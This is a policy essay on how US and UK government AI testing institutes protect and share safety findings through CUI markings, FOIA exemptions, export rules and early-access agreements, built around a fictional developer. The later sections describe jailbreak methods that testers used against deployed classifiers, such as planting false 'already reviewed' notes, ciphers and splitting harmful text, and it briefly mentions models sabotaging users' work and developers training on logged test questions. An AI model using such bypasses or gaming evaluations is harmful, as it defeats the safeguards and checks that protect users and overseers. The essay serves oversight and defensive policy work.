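Officials might well regard page 5 as the most sensitive page after page 4, but the CUI rules give them little help with it. They could still withhold it from the public, since a (U) marking doesn't oblige CAISI to publish anything, but they could not hold recipients to the CUI rules. Page 2 is also arguable, because a cautious official might treat the failure rate there as vulnerability information until the repair is done.

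### How agencies have used the markings

In practice, few reports are as tidy as Merrow's. The best figures come from the Pentagon, which UTEP says has the most mature CUI programme in the government. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Implementation and Oversight of the Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) examined 300 documents from ten parts of the department and found that 46% lacked the CUI header and footer and 48% lacked the block that identifies who applied the marking. Of 31 emails containing CUI, 27 had no header or footer. Nearly a quarter of the staff whose training records were checked had no current CUI certificate. The samples weren't statistical, so the percentages may not hold for the whole department.

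The department's own components reviewed 26,000 documents from 2024 and reported that 11% lacked the identifying block. The gap between that figure and the other review's 48% is a reason to be wary of self-reported compliance, although the two reviews covered different documents.

Overly restrictive markings matter more for peer scrutiny than missing ones, though missing markings make leaks more likely. In the DoD Office of Inspector General's *DoD Policy and Training on Dissemination Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2026), evaluators examined 40 types of document from earlier reviews of military aid to Ukraine. Twenty-eight had no identifying block or still used the old "For Official Use Only" label. The other 12 all carried a dissemination limit, which was FED ONLY or FEDCON in eight cases. The evaluators thought staff might be choosing these codes by default, partly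 because the training material was contradictory. One official guide suggested that the codes allowed sharing with Congress, but the definitions excluded it. The Pentagon agreed to clarify that the default should be no dissemination limit.

If CAISI's staff picked up the same habit, they would mark a jailbreak FED ONLY and the model's developer would never receive it. Nobody has published comparable figures for CAISI.

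Adoption has also been slow. The order dates from 2010, the regulation from 2016 and the Pentagon's instruction from 2020, but US Space Command still had no CUI programme when auditors visited for the 2023 audit. Four intelligence agencies, including the NSA, received a waiver in 2021 that let them keep using the old label on information they shared within the intelligence community. The trade publication ClearanceJobs described a "slow-burn rollout" in its summary of the oversight office's annual report for fiscal 2024.

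In *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026), an industry source says that many contractors don't know exactly what CUI is, despite their best efforts, and that agencies don't always mark it clearly. The confusion would probably be worse for AI findings, which have no CUI category of their own.

### The ban on hiding mistakes

Agencies may not mark information as CUI "to conceal illegality, negligence, ineptitude, or other disreputable circumstances". They also may not mark it to prevent embarrassment to any person, any agency or any of the government's partners, so the ban should apply to cover-ups on a developer's behalf as well as on CAISI's. Page 6 of the Merrow report therefore has to stay unmarked, and CAISI couldn't mark the failure rate on page 2 merely to spare Merrow bad publicity.

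Officials can fairly easily get round the ban on marking information as controlled to avoid embarrassment, because an embarrassing fact can also be commercially sensitive, and "proprietary" is a respectable reason to withhold it. Anyone with authorised access to the information can challenge the marking. The agency must allow anonymous challenges, must not retaliate and must give a timely reply. A challenger who disagrees with the reply can take the dispute to the National Archives. Everyone must keep treating the information as controlled until the challenge is resolved.

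A journalist or researcher without access has no part in this process. The regulation also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. It leaves whistleblower protections unchanged, so an insider who could lawfully report misconduct can still do so when the evidence has a CUI banner on it. The marking doesn't determine whether an outsider can get the document through a records request.

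### The unfinished rules for contractors

The CUI programme has been in force for years, but its rules for contractors are still changing as of late 2026. Defence contractors already have to meet SP 800-171 and report cyber incidents. On 23 June 2026, the council that writes federal procurement rules proposed similar duties for civilian contractors. A companion notice in the Federal Register (2026) opened the paperwork requirements for comment.

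*FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the main changes. For each contract that involves CUI, the agency would fill in a standard form identifying the CUI. Contractors would have to meet a newer version of SP 800-171, Revision 3, and report unauthorised access or disclosure within 72 hours of discovering it. An earlier draft gave them eight hours and also covered suspected incidents. The lawyers Starks interviewed in October thought the final rule could arrive by the end of the year and would probably come before President Trump's term ends.

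The form would help a company that runs AI tests for CAISI under contract, because the company would know at the start which results it had to protect. It would do little for a developer that only lets CAISI test its models under a voluntary agreement, because the rule covers only procurement. That developer's duties would still depend on what it had signed.

The Pentagon had planned to require outside certification of contractors that handle CUI from 10 November 2026, under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, but in July it suspended the requirement, citing the cost and a shortage of assessors. The review that followed drew more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). By late October the task force in charge had outlined short- and medium-term steps (Federal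 News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026). For now the department relies on contractors' own assessments and some government inspections. A contractor that lies about its security can be prosecuted under the False Claims Act, but an agency sending out a dangerous prompt would rather know beforehand that the recipient's network is secure.

### OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE in Britain

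The UK government sorts its information into three tiers, OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET, and most of what civil servants produce is OFFICIAL. OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE is a marking within this lowest tier for information that would do more damage if it got out. It mainly limits the information to people who need it for their work, and they don't normally need a formal security clearance. Unlike CAISI, UK AISI can mark a jailbreak report this way without first finding a law that covers jailbreaks. But outsiders have no public registry of categories they can use to check whether a marking is justified. If UK AISI sends the report to CAISI, the British marking doesn't carry over as an American control. CAISI has to find a CUI category and use the CUI marking, and a finding that doesn't fit any category could lose some of its formal protection.

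### How much scrutiny CUI allows

CUI is good for catching errors quickly because CAISI can send a finding to another agency's testers or to the developer without waiting months for clearances, and non-citizens can take part.

A second lab can repeat the work if it has the prompts, a government purpose and a network that meets SP 800-171. But the agency that made the finding decides who has such a purpose, so it can choose who checks its work. An agency that doubts its results can avoid a check by not giving any other lab access.

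People who have access can dispute a finding among themselves, and Congress, the courts and the Government Accountability Office can receive CUI without signing an agreement. Public debate depends on how much the agency leaves unmarked and chooses to publish. With the Merrow report, outsiders could debate the failure rate and the scoring error but could not judge whether the technique was new. If CAISI had controlled all six pages, they could not have debated any of it. Marking by section is optional, but it does more for accountability than most of the compulsory rules.

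Building on the work is harder. CAISI could give a university group the jailbreaks to test a new filter if it considered the research part of its mission. The group could publish how well the filter performed, but any passage that restated the jailbreaks would also be CUI. Academics who need publications might prefer to work on something else.

The rules give only modest protection to findings that someone could use directly. Unless the agency attaches a dissemination list, they don't limit how many people can read a finding or require anyone to keep count. That is acceptable for a description of a flaw that will soon be fixed. For 30 working prompts against a model that nobody can patch, the minimum is to restrict access to a short list of named people, and classification may be justified if the finding meets the tests for it.

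The larger limitation is that most information about safeguard flaws starts with developers, and the CUI rules don't cover it there. A developer can share it with the government voluntarily, but its lawyers will first want to know who could force the government to release it.

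## Protecting shared findings from records requests and export rules

Suppose Merrow, the fictional developer from the CUI example, finds a jailbreak in its own chatbot and offers to send CAISI a write-up. The public has no right to see the write-up while only Merrow has it, but once CAISI has a copy, anyone in the world can request it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) without giving a reason. If CAISI refuses, the requester can sue, and CAISI has to convince a judge that one of the act's nine exemptions applies.

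Export rules create a separate problem. If Merrow privately shows the write-up to a foreign researcher, even one who works in the same building, US law may treat that as an export.

### Danger alone is not an exemption

None of the nine exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act covers information simply because it is dangerous. Agencies used to get around this by stretching Exemption 2, which concerns internal personnel rules. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Navy had refused to give a Washington state resident data showing how far an explosion at a naval base would reach, arguing that the data could help an attacker. The Supreme Court ruled that Exemption 2 covers only personnel matters and said the Navy had other options, for example classifying the data or asking Congress for a new law.

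A CUI marking doesn't exempt a document from FOIA either, because the marking rests on an executive order and a regulation, which can't override a statute. The CUI rules also tell agencies to apply FOIA when deciding what to release. If a journalist requests CAISI's report on Merrow, the records officer has to find an exemption for each page that CAISI wants to withhold, even if the page is marked CUI.

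CAISI could ask an official to classify a page even after receiving a records request for it. The 2009 executive order on classification allows this if the agency's head, deputy head or senior official for classification oversees the decision for each document. But Merrow's uncleared engineers would then lose the right to read the page.

### Two cases on confidential business information

Merrow's best protection is Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else. Two cases largely determine what counts as confidential.

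After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit, to improve plant safety. INPO compiled reports from employees' candid comments and gave them to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on condition that the NRC wouldn't share them without INPO's consent. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, requested the reports but lost its case in the federal appeals court in Washington. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the court ruled that Exemption 4 protects any commercial information that a provider gives the government voluntarily and would not customarily make public. The Justice Department called this "categorical" protection. Information that companies had to submit was still subject to an older test that was harder to meet and usually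 depended on whether release would cause substantial competitive harm.

The arrangement between INPO and the NRC looks a lot like AI companies' voluntary testing agreements, and it had a drawback. GAO, the congressional audit office, found in 1991 that in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC hadn't issued its own safety notice because INPO had already alerted the industry. Plant operators knew about those problems, but the public might not have, because INPO's reports, unlike the NRC's notices, weren't published.

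The second case began when the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Agriculture Department how much individual shops took in from food stamps. The department lost in the trial court and decided not to appeal, so a grocers' trade association, the Food Marketing Institute, appealed instead. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled for the institute, 6 to 3. According to the Justice Department's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and provides it under an assurance of privacy. Owners no longer have to prove competitive harm. Justice Breyer, writing for the three dissenters, would still have required genuine harm to the owner's business, which would have made it harder to withhold private but harmless information.

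Pollack, Quintero and McCall (2024) note in *Exemption 4* that the majority didn't decide whether information can stay confidential if the government never promised privacy. According to Mondaq's *Department of Justice Issues New Guidance on Exemption 4*, the Justice Department tells agencies that such information can stay confidential unless the government indicated at the time that it would publish it.

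Merrow should therefore get a written promise of confidentiality before it sends anything. CAISI could also use the guidance to support disclosure. If it announced in advance that it would publish failure rates once a developer had fixed a flaw, developers would have only a weak claim that those rates were confidential.

### Who found the flaw matters

Exemption 4 works well for a company's own findings and badly for almost everyone else's.

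| Finding in CAISI's files | Does Exemption 4 protect it? |
|---|---|
| Merrow's write-up of a jailbreak in its own product | Very likely, if Merrow keeps it private |
| Merrow's description of its filters, quoted in CAISI's report | Very likely |
| CAISI's own measurement of how well Merrow's model hacks | Doubtful, because CAISI produced it |
| A university lab's prompts that break Merrow's chatbot | Doubtful, because academic research may not be commercial |

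The closest case for the hacking score is *Bloomberg v. Federal Reserve* (2010), where a federal appeals court ordered the release of details of emergency loans to banks. The court decided that the Federal Reserve had generated the details itself by making the loans, rather than obtaining them from the banks. A score that CAISI measured looks similar, although CAISI could withhold any part that would reveal what Merrow had told it.

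In *Washington Research Project v. HEW* (1974), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a non-commercial scientist's research design was neither a trade secret nor commercial information, even if the scientist wanted to keep it from rivals. So if the fictional university lab sent its 30 working prompts to CAISI under a promise of confidentiality, CAISI might have no legal power to keep that promise. The lab might do better to send the prompts to Merrow, which has an obvious commercial interest in them, and let Merrow pass them on. It could also show the prompts to CAISI's staff on the lab's own computers and leave no copy behind, though any notes the staff took would be government records.

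The Trade Secrets Act makes Exemption 4 much stronger. FOIA exemptions normally let an agency withhold information but don't require it to. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. Courts have read the act as covering at least everything in Exemption 4, so CAISI couldn't simply choose to release Merrow's write-up. If CAISI decided that the exemption didn't apply, a 1987 executive order would normally require it to warn Merrow before releasing the write-up, and Merrow could sue to stop the release. The act doesn't protect the university's prompts if they aren't business information.

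### Results from cooperative research agreements

Congress closed part of the gap for results the government produces in 15 U.S.C. 3710a, the law on cooperative research and development agreements. Under these agreements, a federal laboratory and an outside partner share staff, equipment or data, and the partner may also contribute money.

The law bars the laboratory from disclosing confidential business information that it gets from its partner. The laboratory may also withhold results of the joint work from FOIA requests for up to five years after their creation if they would have been confidential business information had the partner supplied them. This applies even to results that the laboratory's own scientists produce.

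CAISI's hacking score for Merrow's model would probably pass that test, since a developer could easily treat its own score as private. The type of contract could therefore determine whether the score is open to a records request or protected from one until 2031. Merrow's lawyers should check which type the company is signing.

Five years is a long time for an AI result, and the laboratory doesn't have to use all of it. An agreement could end protection when the developer announces a repair. Otherwise a failure rate could stay secret long after the model is out of use, and outsiders would lose the chance to check whether CAISI's tests had predicted how the model behaved in public.

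### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) is a better safeguard for some findings. It protects people who share "cyber threat indicators", meaning information needed to describe things like security vulnerabilities and ways of defeating security controls. Despite the similar initials, the act is separate from CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

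Under the U.S. Code, agencies must withhold a shared indicator from FOIA requesters "without discretion". The indicator is also exempt from state and local records laws, which matters to public universities. Sharing it doesn't waive trade secret protection. The act applies whether or not the information is commercial, so it protects a professor's finding as well as a company's. Courts must also promptly dismiss lawsuits against private parties over sharing that follows the act's rules. A separate antitrust exemption covers competitors who share with one another.

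Whether a jailbreak counts as an indicator depends on what it does. U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) defines "security control" in terms of protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems and their data. As with the CUI category for vulnerabilities, the ChatGPT Agent flaws fit that definition easily, but a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a toxin probably doesn't. The definition of a cybersecurity threat also excludes acts that only violate a consumer product's terms of service, as many jailbreaks do. A jailbreak that makes a model write hacking tools is a borderline case, and a model's tendency to sabotage its users' work is also hard to categorize.

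The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the act doesn't specifically address AI. But Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the act's existing definitions cover much of what AI needs, though he wants Congress to update them (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

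A private party that shares an indicator with the federal government electronically generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's system to get the liability protection. Merrow can't count on that protection if it only emails the write-up to CAISI, which is in the Commerce Department. Homeland Security's system also passes indicators automatically to several other departments, which is useful for a malicious web address that everyone should block but risky for 30 working prompts. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that concentrating sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers.

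The act also limits how the government may use a finding. Agencies can use an indicator to fix flaws, respond to specific serious threats and prosecute certain crimes, but not to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities. Companies may share more freely as a result, but a regulator who learned through this channel that Merrow had known about a flaw for months and done nothing might be unable to act.

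The biggest problem with CISA 2015 is that it keeps expiring. Congress enacted it for ten years and has since renewed it only for short periods.

| Period | Status |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 11 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force, under the bill that ended the shutdown |
| 31 January to 2 February 2026 | Lapsed |
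| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force, under a spending bill |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force, under a stopgap funding bill |

At the start of December 2026, the act was due to expire again on the 11th. As of 30 November, Congress had not passed a replacement for the stopgap, though senators expected another temporary one (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal without an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to remove posts. Business groups are trying to get a ten-year renewal into the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). GOLD EAGLE, the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws, also relies on the act.

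The act's protections continue for anything people shared while it was in force, so a lapse only exposes what they share during the gap. Daniel said he hadn't seen much change among companies that already share, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged new ones from starting. A developer writing its first sharing policy in December 2026 would have good reason to write a second version for use during a lapse.

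### When private sharing counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover goods and technology, which roughly means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country, unless the person is a permanent resident or refugee. Whether the exporter needs a licence depends on the information and the country, and most ordinary technical information needs one only for embargoed countries and certain barred recipients. Lawyers tend to be careful because wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

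The regulations do not cover information published without restrictions, or manuscripts that authors send to co-authors, journal editors or peer reviewers intending to publish them. They also exclude fundamental research, defined much as in the 1985 directive, but researchers lose this exclusion if they accept restrictions on publication for proprietary or national security reasons.

The university lab could therefore post all 30 prompts online without exporting anything under these regulations. If it agreed to keep them secret and sent them to 40 trusted people, the prompts would no longer be free to publish, and the lab would have to check every recipient's nationality. The prompts alone probably wouldn't need a licence for most countries, because no entry on the control list plainly describes them.

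Transcripts of the model's output could be harder to clear. If the jailbroken model wrote tools for breaking into computers, the transcripts might fall under controls on "intrusion software". Those controls make an exception for reporting a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it, so the lab could send the transcripts to Merrow's foreign engineers. The exception may not cover a professor in India who only wanted to check the lab's claim. Details of how to produce a dangerous pathogen face stricter controls, and the State Department has separate rules for military technical data.

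These rules can also change suddenly. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used them against two Anthropic models and gave the company ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a filing in a lawsuit over government AI records.

### The bird flu papers

Records laws and export rules helped defeat one serious attempt to share a dangerous finding with only the people who needed it.

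In 2011 two teams with funding from the US National Institutes of Health changed the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers most often use to stand in for people. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent his to *Nature*.

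The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board advised the authors to publish their general conclusions but leave out the methods and details that would let someone repeat the work. The Department of Health and Human Services agreed and passed on the advice, which wasn't binding. Officials said they were preparing a way to give the full details to people with a legitimate need for them.

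Health officials in countries where H5N1 was circulating in poultry wanted to know which mutations to look for, and vaccine researchers wanted to know whether existing vaccines would work against the new strains. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said the journal's decision would depend heavily on whether the government produced a written, transparent plan for getting the details to responsible scientists who asked.

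The US government never produced a workable way to share the withheld methods from the H5N1 bird flu papers with the people who needed them. If a federal agency held the full papers and handed them out, they would be government records, and FOIA had no exemption that clearly covered them. The methods came from academic research, so they weren't obviously commercial. Export rules were just as much of a problem, because the methods would be unpublished technology for a controlled pathogen and many of the people who most needed them lived abroad. Classification made little sense because the research was unclassified and had been done partly in the Netherlands. Someone would also have had to choose the recipients and stop them from passing the details on.

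In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together flu researchers, journal editors and officials in Geneva. The group concluded that redacting these two papers wasn't viable, because national and international laws were too complicated for anyone to set up a sharing system quickly and the public health need was urgent. They preferred to delay the papers and then publish them in full.

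The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's. The majority thought the revised papers didn't seem to give information that would immediately enable misuse, and that knowing the mutations could help surveillance. Fouchier had also made clear that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air hadn't died from it. On the first day of the meeting, the government issued a new policy for overseeing this kind of research.

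Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed full publication of Fouchier's paper, complained to the National Institutes of Health that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result it did. Even apart from his complaint, the votes are hard to interpret because the board had learned new facts and also that the option it preferred in December wasn't available. Some members may have decided that the papers were safe, and others that full publication was better than keeping the details from everyone.

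The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his revised manuscript to an American journal. He applied under protest and received one in April 2012. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

An AI equivalent might be a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a virus more transmissible. If the developer found it and told CAISI, Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act would protect the report, which is more protection than the flu researchers had. If a university found it, the government would be in nearly the same position as in 2012. CISA 2015 would probably not apply, CUI markings wouldn't determine whether the report had to be released under a records request, and the lab would still need to consider export licences before sending the details to a colleague abroad.

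### Filings that the law requires

California and the European Union instead tell developers what to file with the government and then protect the filings. California does this directly through SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they are meeting their binding duties under the AI Act.

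| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer files | Reports of critical safety incidents; from the largest developers, regular summaries of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally | A safety framework, a report on each of its riskiest models, and reports of serious incidents |
| Who receives it | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
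| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Records requests | State records law doesn't apply to the filings | The Commission can refuse, but a stronger public interest can override commercial secrecy |
| What the public gets | The developer's own published framework and model reports, and a yearly anonymised summary of incidents from 2027 | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where they help to assess or reduce risk |

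The California exemption is simpler than Exemption 4, because nobody has to argue about whether a filing is commercial or whether the state promised to keep it private. But it covers only what the law requires developers to file, and a jailbreak that has hurt nobody usually isn't a critical safety incident. The Office of Emergency Services may also pass reports to the federal government, where FOIA would apply to the copy and Merrow would have to rely on Exemption 4 again. Export rules also apply when American developers send controlled technical details to Brussels.

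SB 53 is stricter than the federal rules about what developers can withhold from the public. A developer may black out parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

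## Giving a government institute early access under a nondisclosure agreement

Reports filed under SB 53 or the EU code give officials the developer's own account of its model. Under an early-access agreement, officials promise confidentiality and can test the model themselves before its public release to look for flaws the company missed. CAISI and UK AISI test models this way, and developers in both countries take part voluntarily.

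### From agreement to release

Suppose Merrow, the fictional developer, is about to release a new chatbot. Testing by a government institute would go roughly like this:

1. Merrow and the institute sign the agreement, which sets out, in more or less detail, what access the testers get.
2. The institute prepares its tests before the model arrives. UK AISI writes down its methods and scoring rules and even drafts the report in advance, so that it can start testing immediately.
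3. Merrow delivers several versions of the model. One has all its protections on, as customers will get it, and others have some or all of them off. One may be a "helpful-only" version, which Merrow has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones.
4. The testers measure what the unprotected versions can do, then try to get the same help from the protected one.
5. They report flaws to Merrow's engineers, often while still testing.
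6. Merrow repairs what it can.
7. The testers attack the repaired version, and the cycle of reports and repairs continues until they stop finding flaws or, more likely, run out of time.
8. Merrow releases the model. The testers may carry on afterwards, since people keep inventing new jailbreaks.

Access to versions of a model with and without its protections lets testers assess its skills and protections separately. If the protected chatbot won't write malware, they can't tell whether it lacks the skill or a filter stopped it. With the filter off, they can measure the skill directly.

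Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI a level of help that journal peer reviewers almost never get. The testers received models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on an easy version and then adapt it to harder ones. Anthropic also told them how its safeguards worked, which weaknesses it already knew about and which specific requests its policies prohibit. They could see live scores from its classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations for harmful content, so they knew whether each change to a prompt was getting them closer to a successful attack. At critical times the two sides were in contact every day.

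### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. When the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025, observers expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI development, but it kept testing models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as partners. NIST announced at the same time that it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios reported that a spokesperson had confirmed the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding. Neither announcement described how the terms had changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the testers now have more access or less.

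A memorandum of understanding usually records what the parties intend to do and gives either side little to enforce in court. Its confidentiality terms can still be binding, so CAISI's staff may have a firm duty to keep Merrow's secrets while Merrow has only a loose commitment to provide the next model. It's also unclear from NIST's announcement whether these are cooperative research agreements, which can shield the government's own results from records requests.

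NIST said the agreements are meant to encourage voluntary improvements to products and to give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of international competition in AI. Those purposes can conflict. CAISI can't help Merrow repair a flaw without telling Merrow about it, but officials who mainly want to know how good American models are at hacking have less reason to share their results. Experts from other agencies also give CAISI regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

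CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but has published far fewer, and the administration reportedly told it in June to stop publishing. NIST didn't break the total down by company or model, so one model tested several times might account for several of the evaluations. Some of the published reports needed no access agreement, such as CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

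By October 2026 CAISI had been renamed again, this time to CAISSI. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its mandate. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Sabotage by the model itself isn't among the examples. The center also has to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That is an odd job for a neutral tester, because a damning report on an American model would help any foreign government that wanted to regulate it.

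### Britain's arrangements and the joint tests

UK AISI has tested models since November 2023, and its access depends on several separate agreements. The British government has memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, and all three include commitments to work with the institute, according to UK AISI. It also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that covers shared data and joint publications. On 5 May 2026, CAISI and UK AISI each announced an agreement with Microsoft. UK AISI's agreement covers testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

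The British and American institutes signed a memorandum with each other and began testing models together in 2024. They published joint results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. According to a summary by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, Anthropic's model matched and sometimes beat human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences when it had access to biology software. Jailbreaks that were already public got past its safeguards in most cases, which the testers thought was consistent with earlier research on other systems.

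Joint testing lets a second team catch mistakes in a finding without disclosing it to anyone outside the two governments and the company. But the check isn't fully independent. If Anthropic had left something out of the access it gave, or the launch date had allowed only two weeks, both teams would have been limited in the same way.

### The terms that decide how much testers can check

An early-access agreement can allow very little scrutiny. A company can truthfully announce that a government institute tested its model even if the testers had only the finished product for three days. How much testers can check depends on six terms of the agreement, and the public knows only part of each.

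| Term | What the public knows | What the public accounts leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | Anthropic provided unprotected models and live classifier scores; OpenAI provided helpful-only versions and its monitoring model's reasoning | Whether either company has to do the same for its next model |
| Time | UK AISI's estimates of how long its tests take | The minimum testing period, if there is one |
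| Choice of tests | The subjects each institute concentrates on | Whether a company can rule out a test |
| Publication | Some results, in institutes' reports and companies' system cards | Who can delay, edit or block a report |
| Retention | UK AISI's view that evaluators need guarantees that companies won't log their tests | Which companies have agreed, and how long testers can keep working prompts |
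| Security | UK AISI's rules on who can see what | CAISI's equivalent rules, and who is liable if a test causes damage |

The retention terms protect the institute as well as Merrow. If Merrow logged the institute's questions, it could train its next model to do well on them, and the institute would have to write new ones. Merrow still needs enough detail to trust the results and fix the problems. In 2024, UK AISI was still working out with companies how much it could tell them without revealing its full testing method.

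UK AISI limits who sees a company's information by dividing its staff into groups, each with a list of named members. It uses one code name for each main AI company and another for each pre-deployment test, so that a misdirected email doesn't reveal which model is coming. These measures are about as strict as the dissemination list on Merrow's CUI annex, and the institute could adopt them without a new law.

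### What the testers found and what the companies repaired

Anthropic's account, from September 2025, is the most detailed. It covers the classifiers that it uses to detect and block jailbreaks.

| What the testers did | How Anthropic responded |
|---|---|
| Got past a classifier by adding false notes, such as a claim that a person had already reviewed the content | Patched the weakness |
| Built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that the usual detection missed them | Restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack |
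| Disguised requests with ciphers and substituted characters | Improved its detection of disguised content |
| Broke harmful text into harmless-looking pieces | Made targeted changes to its filters |
| Wrote software that gradually turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one | Was still using the result to improve its safeguards |

Anthropic's restructuring of its safeguards is the best evidence that deep access works. If a stranger had sent in one prompt that got past the safeguards, Anthropic could have just blocked that prompt. But the testers had studied the safeguards' design, and their findings convinced the company that the design itself was the problem.

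But Anthropic wrote this account and chose the examples, and it could present almost all of them favorably. It gave no figures for how long the attacks took or how many flaws remained unfixed. It didn't report how well the restructured safeguards held up when the testers attacked them again, although it did continue to give the testers its latest systems.

OpenAI published a similar account the same month. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could, under certain conditions, have let an attacker take remote control of a user's session and impersonate the user. The full attack required expertise in both ordinary software flaws and AI agents, an uncommon combination. UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI changed the products, its policy enforcement and its classifier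 training.

When the business magazine Raconteur profiled UK AISI, it counted only two detailed evaluations that the institute had published. By then, the institute had also evaluated 22 anonymised models in an exercise with 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards. More than 62,000 attempts, or about one in 29, produced harmful behaviour, and every model failed at least some of the time.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers more than 30 systems. For some types of malicious request, the institute found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. When testers tried to jailbreak Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they could mostly use jailbreaks they found online. Safeguards have clearly improved at some companies. The institutes' testing probably helped, though companies also have their own security teams and pay outsiders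 to report flaws.

The institute didn't name the two models in its comparison, because it was describing trends rather than ranking products. This means a hospital can't use the result to choose a chatbot. The improvement also hasn't been steady, as the quick jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 showed.

### Too little time

In 2024 UK AISI described three levels of testing. Light, automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they show something worrying, the institute spends another one to two weeks on standard tests, in which people look for better ways to draw out the model's abilities. A serious finding leads to full attacks on the model by experts and sometimes studies with human volunteers, which can take several weeks.

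If Merrow delivers its model three weeks before launch and the institute does one level of testing at a time, the standard tests will finish between a week before the launch and a week after it. If the most thorough level takes three weeks, all three levels would take five to seven weeks, not including time for Merrow to fix the flaws and the institute to test the fixes. The institute could overlap the levels, and it described all three as an ideal it was still working towards. But a company racing to release its model isn't likely to wait seven weeks unless it has to.

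An institute can save time by testing a "proxy", an earlier model that is close to the final one. But it is hard to know how similar the two models are. UK AISI called the definition of similarity an open scientific question, and a few more weeks of training could change what a model can do.

Testers need money as well as time. The UK institute warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An agent that can't break into a simulated network on a small computing budget might succeed on one ten times larger, which a foreign intelligence service could afford.

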